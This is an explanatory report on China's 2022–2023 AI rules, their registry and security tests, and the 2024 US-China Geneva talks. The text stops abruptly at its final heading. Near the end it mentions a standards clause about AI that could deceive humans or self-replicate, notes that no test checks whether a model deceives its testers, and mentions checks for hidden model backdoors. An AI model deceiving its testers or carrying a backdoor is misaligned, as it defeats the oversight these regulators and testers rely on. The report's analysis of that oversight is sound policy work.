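# China's AI rules of 2022–2023 and its position at the 2024 Geneva talks with the United States

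## The Geneva meeting and the origins of China's three AI rules

On 14 May 2024, officials from China and the United States met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on artificial intelligence (AI). China already had three binding national rules in force, covering recommendation algorithms (the software that selects what people see in a news or video app), synthetic media such as deepfakes, and generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of all three and was part of the Chinese delegation.

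The Geneva talks came out of a summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The two leaders agreed that the risks of advanced AI systems needed attention and that their governments should hold talks on making AI safer, according to the single sentence on AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called this a modest result and said the form and substance of the talks were still unclear and the Chinese wording was vaguer than the American. Over the next six months, the two sides held several conversations just to set an agenda, according to Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024).

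Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, who was in charge of technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was their co-chair, according to the ministry's readout in a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies:

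- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does the state's economic planning
- the CAC
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

On a press call before the meeting, American officials ruled out joint research and any bargaining over technology controls, and described the purpose as an exchange of views, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). An official told reporters that both sides would discuss their "respective domestic approaches" to addressing AI risks (The Washington Times, 2024). The Americans planned to describe voluntary commitments by leading companies and mandatory safety tests of AI products, Keaten (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level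 dialogue on artificial intelligence*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry described a wider agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

The American officials wanted the emphasis on "advanced systems", which suggests they had in mind frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. Han reported that the two governments also meant to explain to each other how they define "risk" and "safety", but Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns harm that a system might do by accident or through its own behavior, while security concerns attackers, or the state and public order. China's rules require some providers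 to carry out an *anquan* assessment. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, translates this as a "security" assessment in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), and adds that "safety" would also be correct. Context does not always show which is meant. An American who hears that China already requires safety assessments of AI could easily imagine a different test from the one Chinese companies carry out.

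Both governments list the CAC among the participants. The talks took place behind closed doors, and what its officials did there is not public. The two governments published separate summaries, which Keaten and Chan (2024) compared in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. Neither summary names any of the three rules. Since domestic approaches were on the agenda, it is reasonable to infer that the CAC, as the agency behind the rules, came to help explain them. The rest of the delegation supports this inference only in part. The industry ministry, which co-signed the first two rules, attended. The Ministry of Public Security also co-signed both but is on neither government's list, though the American list may be incomplete. The science ministry attended but had not signed either rule.

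Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua University scholar, wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two countries held no official dialogue on AI in the two years after the Geneva meeting. In September 2026 they discussed AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days after that report, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

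### The regulator and the standing of its rules

The CAC dates from 2014. It belongs to the Communist Party's bureaucracy but also has a second identity within the government, an arrangement known as "one organization with two nameplates". Its main job has always been controlling online content, and it has added cybersecurity, data policy and many other internet matters. Sheehan's second paper, *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024), describes how the CAC writes a rule. One of its dozen or more bureaus leads the drafting, sometimes after hearing from over a hundred experts in universities, think tanks and companies. The draft goes to the other bureaus and then to the other ministries before the CAC publishes it for comment. A revised version goes to the ministries again, and some of them co-sign the final text, which gives the CAC allies in the bureaucracy and more people to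 enforce the rule.

| Rule | Draft | Signed | In force | Issuing bodies of the final text | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC, with the ministries of public security and of industry and information technology, and the State Administration for Market Regulation | Algorithms that select or rank content, and some that set prices or work schedules |
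| Deep synthesis rules | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, with the ministries of public security and of industry and information technology | AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video |
| Generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | Published 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC with other regulators | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |

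None of the three rules is a law in the strict sense. Laws come from the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its standing committee. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws, and individual ministries and agencies issue rules, which rank below both. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) places the recommendation rules in this lowest tier, as a "departmental rule" that applies nationwide.

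The text of the rules shows that they rank below laws and administrative regulations. Article 1 of the recommendation rules (Cyberspace Administration of China, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*, 2021) cites as its basis the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and an older State Council regulation on internet services. Article 2 gives way wherever a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The deep synthesis rules (Cyberspace Administration of China, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) open in almost the same words.

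The rules' lower rank makes little practical difference to companies, which must follow them anyway, but it lets regulators act faster. Regulators can issue a rule on one application, watch how it works, and issue another if the first falls short, which is roughly what happened between 2021 and 2023. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing a general AI law for the legislature. Sheehan expected that law to build on the ministry rules, much as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had followed narrower internet rules.

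### News feeds and delivery riders

Sheehan does not think China wrote these rules to improve its standing abroad. He calls international leadership in AI regulation a "nice-to-have" for Beijing. His best evidence is that China first regulated recommendation algorithms, which hardly figure in the international debate about AI, and that the recommendation rules do not even use the term "artificial intelligence". He starts from the finished texts and traces their terms and provisions back through state media, policy documents and conversations with people who advised on the drafting. Outsiders could not see most of that drafting, so some of the links he finds are firmer than others.

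The first rule can be traced to a news app, Toutiao ("Headlines"), which was launched in 2012 by ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories for each user, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao should not try to instill values in its users, and rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief. His remarks were badly timed, because Xi had recently demanded that official media serve the party. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, ran an editorial that did not mention Toutiao but argued that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the paper's website criticized recommendation algorithms three days in a row.

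The CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. Zhang apologized publicly.

Sheehan argues that the main issue with Toutiao was who decides what Chinese people read, though some of the complaints, about dubious medical advertising, copyright infringement and near-pornographic content, would have troubled a regulator anywhere. With newspapers and websites, the party could always find a person to hold responsible for featuring a story. Toutiao left that decision to an algorithm that followed each reader's interests. Sheehan's argument fits the timing of the press campaign, since state media rarely used the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" until the attacks on Toutiao began. By December 2020 the party's Central Committee had put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a long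 list of legal problems to address by 2025, and the CAC published its draft eight months later.

The CAC's August draft also included protections for workers whose hours and pay an algorithm sets, a subject with no obvious connection to news. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* had published an investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. It described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 percent of the food-delivery market, cut delivery times so far that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article spread quickly and state media joined in the criticism. In July 2021 the State Council and then a group of seven agencies told the platforms to loosen their algorithms. The link between the article and the draft is one of the firmer ones, because advisers on the drafting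 told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the provision. Although the government acted on the riders' conditions, police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

Evidence for other additions is weaker. The final version added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition and the signature of the State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority. Sheehan infers that the agency asked for the ban.

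The algorithm registry, a government database in which providers must file details of influential algorithms, has two possible sources. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, an expert also pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use. Unlike that directory, China's registry collects information about private companies and leaves out the government's own algorithms.

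### Face swaps and a milder name

The deep synthesis rules began with face-swapped celebrity videos. In February 2019 a user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and within two days he had taken it down and apologized. By April a legislative subcommittee had proposed civil code amendments against using technology to fake a person's likeness. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and in November the CAC and two other bodies issued a rule on online audio and video that required labels on faked material. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably rushed out in response to the outcry over Zao and was too vague to last.

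Chinese policy debate mostly used the word "deepfakes". Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had reason to dislike the word because its streaming, film and games businesses all stood to gain from AI-generated content. In a May 2020 report, its in-house think tank called the blanket use of "deepfake" "amateur and unscientific" and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The think tank conceded that the technology could be used for fraud and election interference, but warned governments against regulating in a hurry. The Central Committee still wrote of "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the CAC used "deep synthesis" in the title of its January 2022 draft.

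It is uncertain how the term "deep synthesis" got into the rule. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan credits Tencent with introducing and popularizing it. In his 2024 paper, he keeps that account but leaves open whether the company lobbied for the term or the drafters picked it up from the policy debate. He also suspects that Tencent's campaign partly backfired. A rule on deepfakes might have covered only swapped faces and cloned voices, whereas "deep synthesis" also covers AI-written text and image enhancement. The regulators may have wanted that breadth anyway.

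### ChatGPT

The CAC and its two partner ministries signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022. Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT.

On paper, the new deep synthesis rules already covered chatbots, since their definition includes technology for generating text. The CAC nonetheless judged the rules insufficient, and Sheehan gives several reasons. Regulators had drafted them with fake video and audio in mind, where labels are useful, but labels help less with text from a chatbot that people use for many purposes. The rules also applied only to services provided through the internet, which left out offline systems.

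A new draft was ready by April 2023. It apparently came from the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, while the legal affairs bureau seems to have handled the first two. The draft covered nearly the same applications as the deep synthesis rules but required much more of providers, including that training data and output be "true and accurate". No developer of large language models knew how to guarantee that. Scholars and companies objected in an unusually open debate about how to control content without stifling an industry that the government also wanted to lead the world. In July, the regulators published the final measures, which they labeled "interim" and which were significantly less restrictive.

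## How the three rules work

### The algorithm registry

All three rules rely on the algorithm registry, which the recommendation rules created. Article 24 of those rules requires a filing only from services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). These are services that could sway what the public thinks or bring people together to act. None of the three rules defines either phrase or sets a threshold, such as a number of users. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared China's registry with Britain's and found that in practice the filing requirement covers all AI services open to the Chinese public, including those developed abroad.

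Under Article 24, a provider must file within ten working days of starting its service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. According to Pi and colleagues, the CAC's online forms also require the company's business license, the identity papers of the person responsible for the algorithm and a signed letter of commitment. The company must also describe its data sources, the model's design and logic, each way users reach the algorithm, and the product's number of monthly users.

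The self-assessment report follows one of seven CAC templates, depending on the kind of algorithm. Companies with recommendation or ranking algorithms write mainly about bias, manipulation and users' freedom to choose, while those with generative AI write about national security, misinformation and harmful output. Each algorithm needs its own filing. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app because functions such as personalized recommendation and content filtering count separately.

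The public sees very little of this material: the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and a filing number. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began publishing these details in August 2022, in batches of Word files that anyone wanting an overview had to download and combine. Getting an overview has probably become easier since 9 November 2026, when the CAC replaced the old filing website with a single system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, partly so that the public could look up filings online. The CAC announced no change in how much companies must disclose.

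The two later rules use the same registry. Article 19 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) extends the filing duty to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) refers providers back to the recommendation rules. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has English versions of both.

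Services that meet the public-opinion test also need a security assessment under Article 27 of the recommendation rules, Article 20 of the deep synthesis rules and Article 17 of the generative AI measures. All three articles leave the method to other state regulations. Article 15 of the deep synthesis rules requires a further assessment for any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, or that depicts objects or scenes that might affect national security or the nation's image. A company can carry out this assessment itself or hire a professional body to do it.

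### What services may show

Article 6 of the recommendation rules obliges providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a stock phrase for upbeat content that the party approves of. Article 11 requires companies to set up a way for staff to intervene manually, and to show content that fits mainstream values in the most visible places: front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. Yet Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate topic lists or trending searches to influence public opinion or avoid supervision. Article 14 seems to be aimed at companies that rig the lists for their own purposes, which would make it consistent with Article 11.

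News is under tighter control. Under Article 13, a platform that carries news needs a permit and may not generate fake news or distribute news from outlets outside the range the state has set. Article 6 of the deep synthesis rules also bars users from making or spreading fake news with the technology. None of the three rules defines fake news, so officials have wide discretion over what counts as fake.

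Providers have to do much of the policing. Article 9 of the recommendation rules requires them to keep a database of features for recognizing illegal and harmful material. When they find illegal information, they must stop its spread, keep records and report it to the authorities. Article 10 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers of synthetic media to review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by software or by hand. Article 11 requires them to correct false information made with their service.

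Article 4 of the generative AI measures cites the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of twelve values, including prosperity, patriotism and friendliness. It then lists what services may not generate, including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. The same article requires steps to prevent discrimination by race, faith, sex, age, health and several other characteristics, both in choosing training data and in the finished service. The recommendation rules have no such clause. Their draft barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but regulators deleted those words from the final version, as Toner and colleagues noted.

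### Labels and consent

The deep synthesis rules require two kinds of label. Under Article 16, providers must add a technical mark that does not interfere with use to everything users make or edit with their service, and must keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where content might confuse or mislead the public. It covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic virtual scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. For milder editing, providers only have to offer users a way to add a label. Article 18 bans removing or hiding the labels.

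Under Article 9 of the recommendation rules, platforms that distribute synthetic content must also label any they find unlabeled before letting it circulate further. The app that makes a face-swapped video should therefore label it, and if it doesn't, the video site that recommends the video should.

The rules regulate consent less directly, through the user. When a tool can edit faces or voices, Article 14 of the deep synthesis rules requires the company to prompt the user to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. The company does not have to contact the person or check that the user did. However, Article 9 requires it to verify each user's real identity, for example by phone number or identity card, before letting that user publish anything.

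### Users, shoppers and riders

The recommendation rules also give users rights. Article 16 requires companies to tell users that an algorithm is at work and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. Article 17 lets users turn off personalization or all recommendations, and select or delete the tags a company has attached to their profile. If an algorithm has a major influence on a user's interests, the company must give that user an explanation. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and Articles 18 and 19 add protections for children and for the elderly, such as monitoring for fraud.

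Article 21 bars a company from using what it knows of a customer's tastes and buying habits to charge that customer an unreasonably different price. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for ordinary discounts, but the article contains no test for telling these from unreasonable price differences.

Article 20 requires companies to protect the pay, rest and vacation of delivery riders and other platform workers, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders, calculate pay and set working hours. It specifies no minimum delivery time or maximum shift.

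The penalties for breaking these rules are uneven. Under Article 31, a company that hides its algorithm's workings, offers no off switch or fails to file gets a warning and a deadline to comply, unless a higher law already sets the penalty. If it refuses or the case is serious, it faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000), which is trivial for a large platform. Article 32 covers the provisions on workers and prices and most of the content duties, but it sets no fine, so officials have to find a penalty in another law or rule.

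### The generative AI measures

The generative AI measures also cover how a model is built. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, to respect intellectual property, and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data, a standard a company can meet by showing effort.

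Article 9 may be the most demanding provision, because it makes the provider responsible as the producer of online content. A chatbot company is therefore responsible for what its model writes, much as a publisher is for an article, even though a user prompted the text and no employee read it first. Article 22 also defines providers to include companies that offer a model through a programming interface (API), so selling access to other businesses does not by itself exempt a company from the measures.

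Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also keep the model from producing the content again, through measures such as further training. When users break the law, the provider must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and must also keep records and report the matter.

Article 19 requires a provider to explain to inspectors, on request, where its training data came from, what types it contains, how workers labeled it and how the algorithm works, and to give them technical help. The inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Under Article 21, most penalties come from existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, regulators can warn or publicly criticize the provider,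 order corrections and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

### A worked example: launching a chatbot

Suppose a Chinese company trains its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot that also makes and edits images. The table covers the process from training to inspection.

| Stage | What the company must do | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Use lawful data; write clear rules for the workers who label it and spot-check their work | Generative AI measures, Articles 7 and 8 |
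| Design | Take steps against banned content and discrimination | Generative AI measures, Article 4 |
| Assessment | Assess the security of the service, and of the image tool if it can handle faces | Generative AI measures, Article 17; deep synthesis rules, Article 15 |
| Filing | File the algorithm with the registry | Generative AI measures, Article 17; deep synthesis rules, Article 19; recommendation rules, Article 24 |
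| Release | Display the filing number; pass the app store's check of its filing and assessment | Deep synthesis rules, Articles 13 and 19 |
| A user signs up | Verify the user's identity, sign a service agreement and guard against overuse by children | Deep synthesis rules, Article 9; generative AI measures, Articles 9 and 10 |
| The user uploads a colleague's photo to alter the face | Prompt the user to get the colleague's consent; mark and visibly label the result | Deep synthesis rules, Articles 14, 16 and 17; generative AI measures, Article 12 |
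| The chatbot writes something illegal | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report | Generative AI measures, Article 14 |
| Inspectors call | Explain the training data and the algorithm, and give technical help | Generative AI measures, Article 19 |
| The service changes or closes | Update the filing within 10 working days of a change, or cancel it within 20 of closing | Recommendation rules, Article 24 |

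A company that builds its chatbot on another firm's model has an easier route if that model's filing is already complete. The company can register its application with the local office of the CAC. It must then show the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently in the product or on its details page.

### Filing on paper and approval in practice

Read literally, Article 24 lets a company launch a service and file within ten days afterwards. Article 25 gives officials 30 working days to accept a complete filing, and the only ground it mentions for refusal is incomplete paperwork. Pi and colleagues nevertheless describe the system as "pre-market approval". They write that a company cannot legally deploy its service without a filing number, and that one that tries risks removal from the market, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. The role of app stores partly explains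 the discrepancy between this account and Article 24. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires app stores to check filings, and some have removed apps that did not comply and now ask for a filing number before listing a new one.

The gap is widest for large generative models. Ordinary algorithms go through a procedural check online. The developer of a large model must also submit its service agreement, data-labeling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, then go through repeated consultations and tests with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage. Article 23 of the generative AI measures leaves permits to laws and administrative regulations, so the measures themselves create no license, but the process may have the same effect for a developer that cannot release its model until officials are satisfied.

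Pi and colleagues compiled the CAC's lists of registered algorithms and counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations by November 2025. The registry began with recommendation algorithms, but generative AI accounted for nearly 88 percent of the total. About three-quarters of the organizations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent had filed 33 and ByteDance 23.

The CAC (国家网信办) keeps a separate count of generative AI services, which it updated in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications built on filed models had registered locally. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local registrations more than doubled in those ten months. Companies sometimes also have a financial reason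 to file. Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine in the recommendation rules.

Regulators act on breaches after release. In April 2026 the CAC found that the video editor CapCut, the Cat Box app and the Instant Dream AI website had failed to label AI-generated content properly. Local officials summoned the companies, ordered corrections and issued warnings, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). The CAC cited the generative AI measures, the Cybersecurity Law and a newer rule on labeling.

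Britain's register is nearly the reverse of China's. It covers algorithms that public bodies use, and central government departments have had to contribute since February 2024. Anyone can search the entries, which set out data sources, risks and how staff use each tool, but no regulator checks them and departments face no penalty for failing to contribute. The register had about eighty entries by 2025. One 2022 entry describes a police tool for predicting domestic abuse and includes a commitment to complete an impact assessment before the police use it. Pi and colleagues found that the entry still had no assessment in 2025, and they learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. China's regulator receives far more detail and can block a product. Outsiders learn little about any single algorithm there, but the combined lists give a useful overview of the industry.

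It is much less clear how well Chinese officials can use what they collect. When CAC representatives first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan, who relays this account, thinks such meetings are awkward but probably necessary, because they show regulators what they do not know and whom they need to hire. Those early meetings are a poor guide to the CAC's expertise after several years and thousands of filings. But Pi and colleagues, who worked mainly from public documents, could not observe how officials verify the technical material or determine whether they have the capacity to do so.

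## What the rules show about Beijing's view of AI risk

As written, the rules require a company to file its algorithm and assess its security only if the service could sway public opinion or mobilize people. Software that unfairly rejects a bank's loan applicants could do a lot of harm without meeting that test. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, conclude that China classifies AI risk primarily by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, not by the harm it might do to individual rights. Their paper is mostly about statistical testing and covers China in only a paragraph, but specialists hold similar views. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, see the safety of information and content as the concern common to all three rules.

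The public-opinion test determines which services officials examine, but companies' duties on discrimination and privacy apply to every generative AI service for the public, whether or not it has to file. The test alone is therefore not enough to establish what Beijing was worried about.

### Four possible motives

According to Sheehan, the party's overriding goal is to make AI serve its political agenda, above all by controlling information to keep society stable. Its second goal is to deal with AI's effects on people's lives and work, and its third is to make China the world leader in AI, which a 2017 government plan set as a goal for 2030. Sheehan ranks leadership in AI governance last, as the "nice-to-have".

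The CAC exists to control online content, so any rule it drafts is likely to be about content, whatever else worries the leadership. This weakens the main evidence that Beijing puts control first, which is that regulators began with online content. Other parts of the state were thinking about different risks. In September 2021 a committee connected to the science ministry issued ethical norms under which humans should keep control over AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. Those norms were high-level guidance, while the CAC's rules were binding, which is better evidence of priorities than the CAC's choice of subject. The rules are also not good evidence of Xi's personal views. He called in 2018 for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan found no sign that he directed the drafting.

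The evidence on social harms is harder to interpret because it often fits the first motive too. Either fear of unrest or concern about injuries would have led a government to protect delivery riders after the public outcry. Other provisions, such as those that let users turn off personalized recommendations or protect shoppers from unfair prices, have little to do with control and bring the party no obvious benefit. Sheehan thinks the academics, journalists and officials who shaped the rules were struggling with much the same problems as their counterparts abroad, within tighter political limits.

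As for leadership in governance, Article 6 of the generative AI measures encourages China to take part in writing international rules. But Sheehan points out that nobody outside China used the term "deep synthesis", and that Chinese policy analysts saw going first as a disadvantage. They had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it was moving too slowly. His paper dates from July 2023, so it is evidence about why China wrote the rules, not about how useful they later became to its diplomats.

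### What regulators gave up in 2023

The changes regulators made to the generative AI measures in three months are the best evidence on the trade-off between control and industrial growth. The table compares the April draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text, July 2023 |
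|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Effective measures" to increase them |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that meet the public-opinion test |
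| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline, and report to the authorities |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None specified |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Research and non-public use | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |

The draft also required users to give their real identities. The final measures dropped this requirement too (Library of Congress, *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, 2023), but the deep synthesis rules still imposed it and covered much of the same technology. Dropping the fine made little difference because regulators could still suspend a service. The change to the accuracy requirement mattered far more, because every chatbot would have been permanently in breach of the draft version.

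Regulators did not make the same concessions on political content. The final list of banned material adds content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, which the draft did not explicitly mention. The final measures also add a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. But regulators dropped a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, and narrowed the ban on "false information" to information that is both fake and harmful. A chatbot that gave the wrong date for a battle would probably have violated the draft but not the final measures.

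These changes support Sheehan's view that control came first. They fit less well with his ranking of social harms above industrial growth, because regulators dropped the protection of adults against addiction and a ban on profiling users from what they type, both of which would have restricted companies. The final text does protect privacy in other ways, by forbidding the collection of unnecessary personal information and giving people the right to see and copy their data.

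Zou and Zhang find a similar shift toward growth elsewhere in the text. The final measures cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress among their legal foundations, which the draft did not, and Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. Some prominent Chinese scholars had argued that an underdeveloped AI industry was the real source of insecurity. One of them, the jurist Wang Liming, considered falling behind technologically the greatest danger. The CAC published the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version, including the state planning agency and the science ministry, both of which have reasons to want a strong industry.

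### The exemption for research and non-public use

Article 2 of the final measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. How much this changed the draft is debatable. Zou and Zhang say that the draft had a much wider scope, and DigiChina's English version of it applies to research and development as well as to public services. But the draft's Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only people who develop or use the technology to serve the public, in which case the regulators made an existing limit explicit.

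The measures required an assessment only for a public launch, and this limit matters for frontier risks. Suppose a developer trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Before any public launch, thieves could copy the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could behave dangerously while the company was testing it or using it for its own research.

The exemption makes more sense if regulators saw harmful content as the main danger. A chatbot that the public cannot use cannot spread rumors to the public, so regulators could help the industry by leaving laboratories alone without giving up much control over information.

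Other rules partly fill the gap, including a regulation on ethics reviews in science and technology that covers highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. That regulation also covers algorithms capable of mobilizing public opinion, so the concern with content appears there too.

### The tests behind the security assessment

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued detailed instructions for the security assessment on 29 February 2024, eleven weeks before the Geneva meeting. It drafted the document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), with Baidu, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Chinese drafters' own English title uses "security", but translators at Georgetown University chose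 "safety" because they thought the document was mainly about preventing accidents.

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate the Core Socialist Values, such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, including infringing intellectual property and leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
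- two kinds of unreliable output in sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counseling

Companies test their training data and their model's answers against this list.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
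| Model's answers, checked separately by hand, by keyword and by classification software | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test checks that a chatbot doesn't avoid violations simply by refusing to answer. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses to discuss them can fail, so developers have to teach it acceptable answers.

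The pass marks are averages, so a model could fail every question on one risk and still pass the test of its answers. A company's bank must contain at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk. If a model failed all 50 questions on inciting separatism in a bank of 2,000, its score on the whole bank would fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

The political and discrimination risks get the most attention. Each needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for the others, and companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords that covers these two groups. The document also requires companies to check that the supply of chips and software is stable, a clause that Georgetown's translators note was not in the October 2023 draft. This requirement has more to do with industrial policy than with protecting the public.

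One sentence of the general provisions covers frontier risks. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to pay attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Before the Geneva talks, Chinese standards-writers had already included in an official document several of the dangers that most worry Western AI safety researchers.

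The sentence about these dangers has no test attached to it. It is in chapter four, and the assessment covers only chapters five to eight. None of the dangers is among the 31 risks either. A request for a nerve-agent recipe might still count as an "obviously extreme" question that the model must refuse, or fall under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But no part of the assessment measures whether a model could give real help to someone making a weapon or deceive the people testing it.

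On 1 November 2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) replaced the document as a national standard. It keeps the 31 risks and the pass marks, and adds checks for hidden backdoors in models and rules for AI that runs on a user's own device. It drops the sentence on deception, self-replication and weapons. The new standard is aimed mainly at services that meet the public-opinion test, and it may omit the warning because companies had no way to test for those risks. The omission does not prove that Beijing had lost interest in them, since they appeared in other documents by then.

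### How broad the rules are

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) gives the best support for the opposing view, that the rules are about much more than political speech. Its researchers collected eight government policies from China, the European Union and the United States, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They read every line without help from language models and sorted the risks into a common list with four levels, from four broad groups down to 314 specific risks. They compared the governments at the third level, which has 45 categories.

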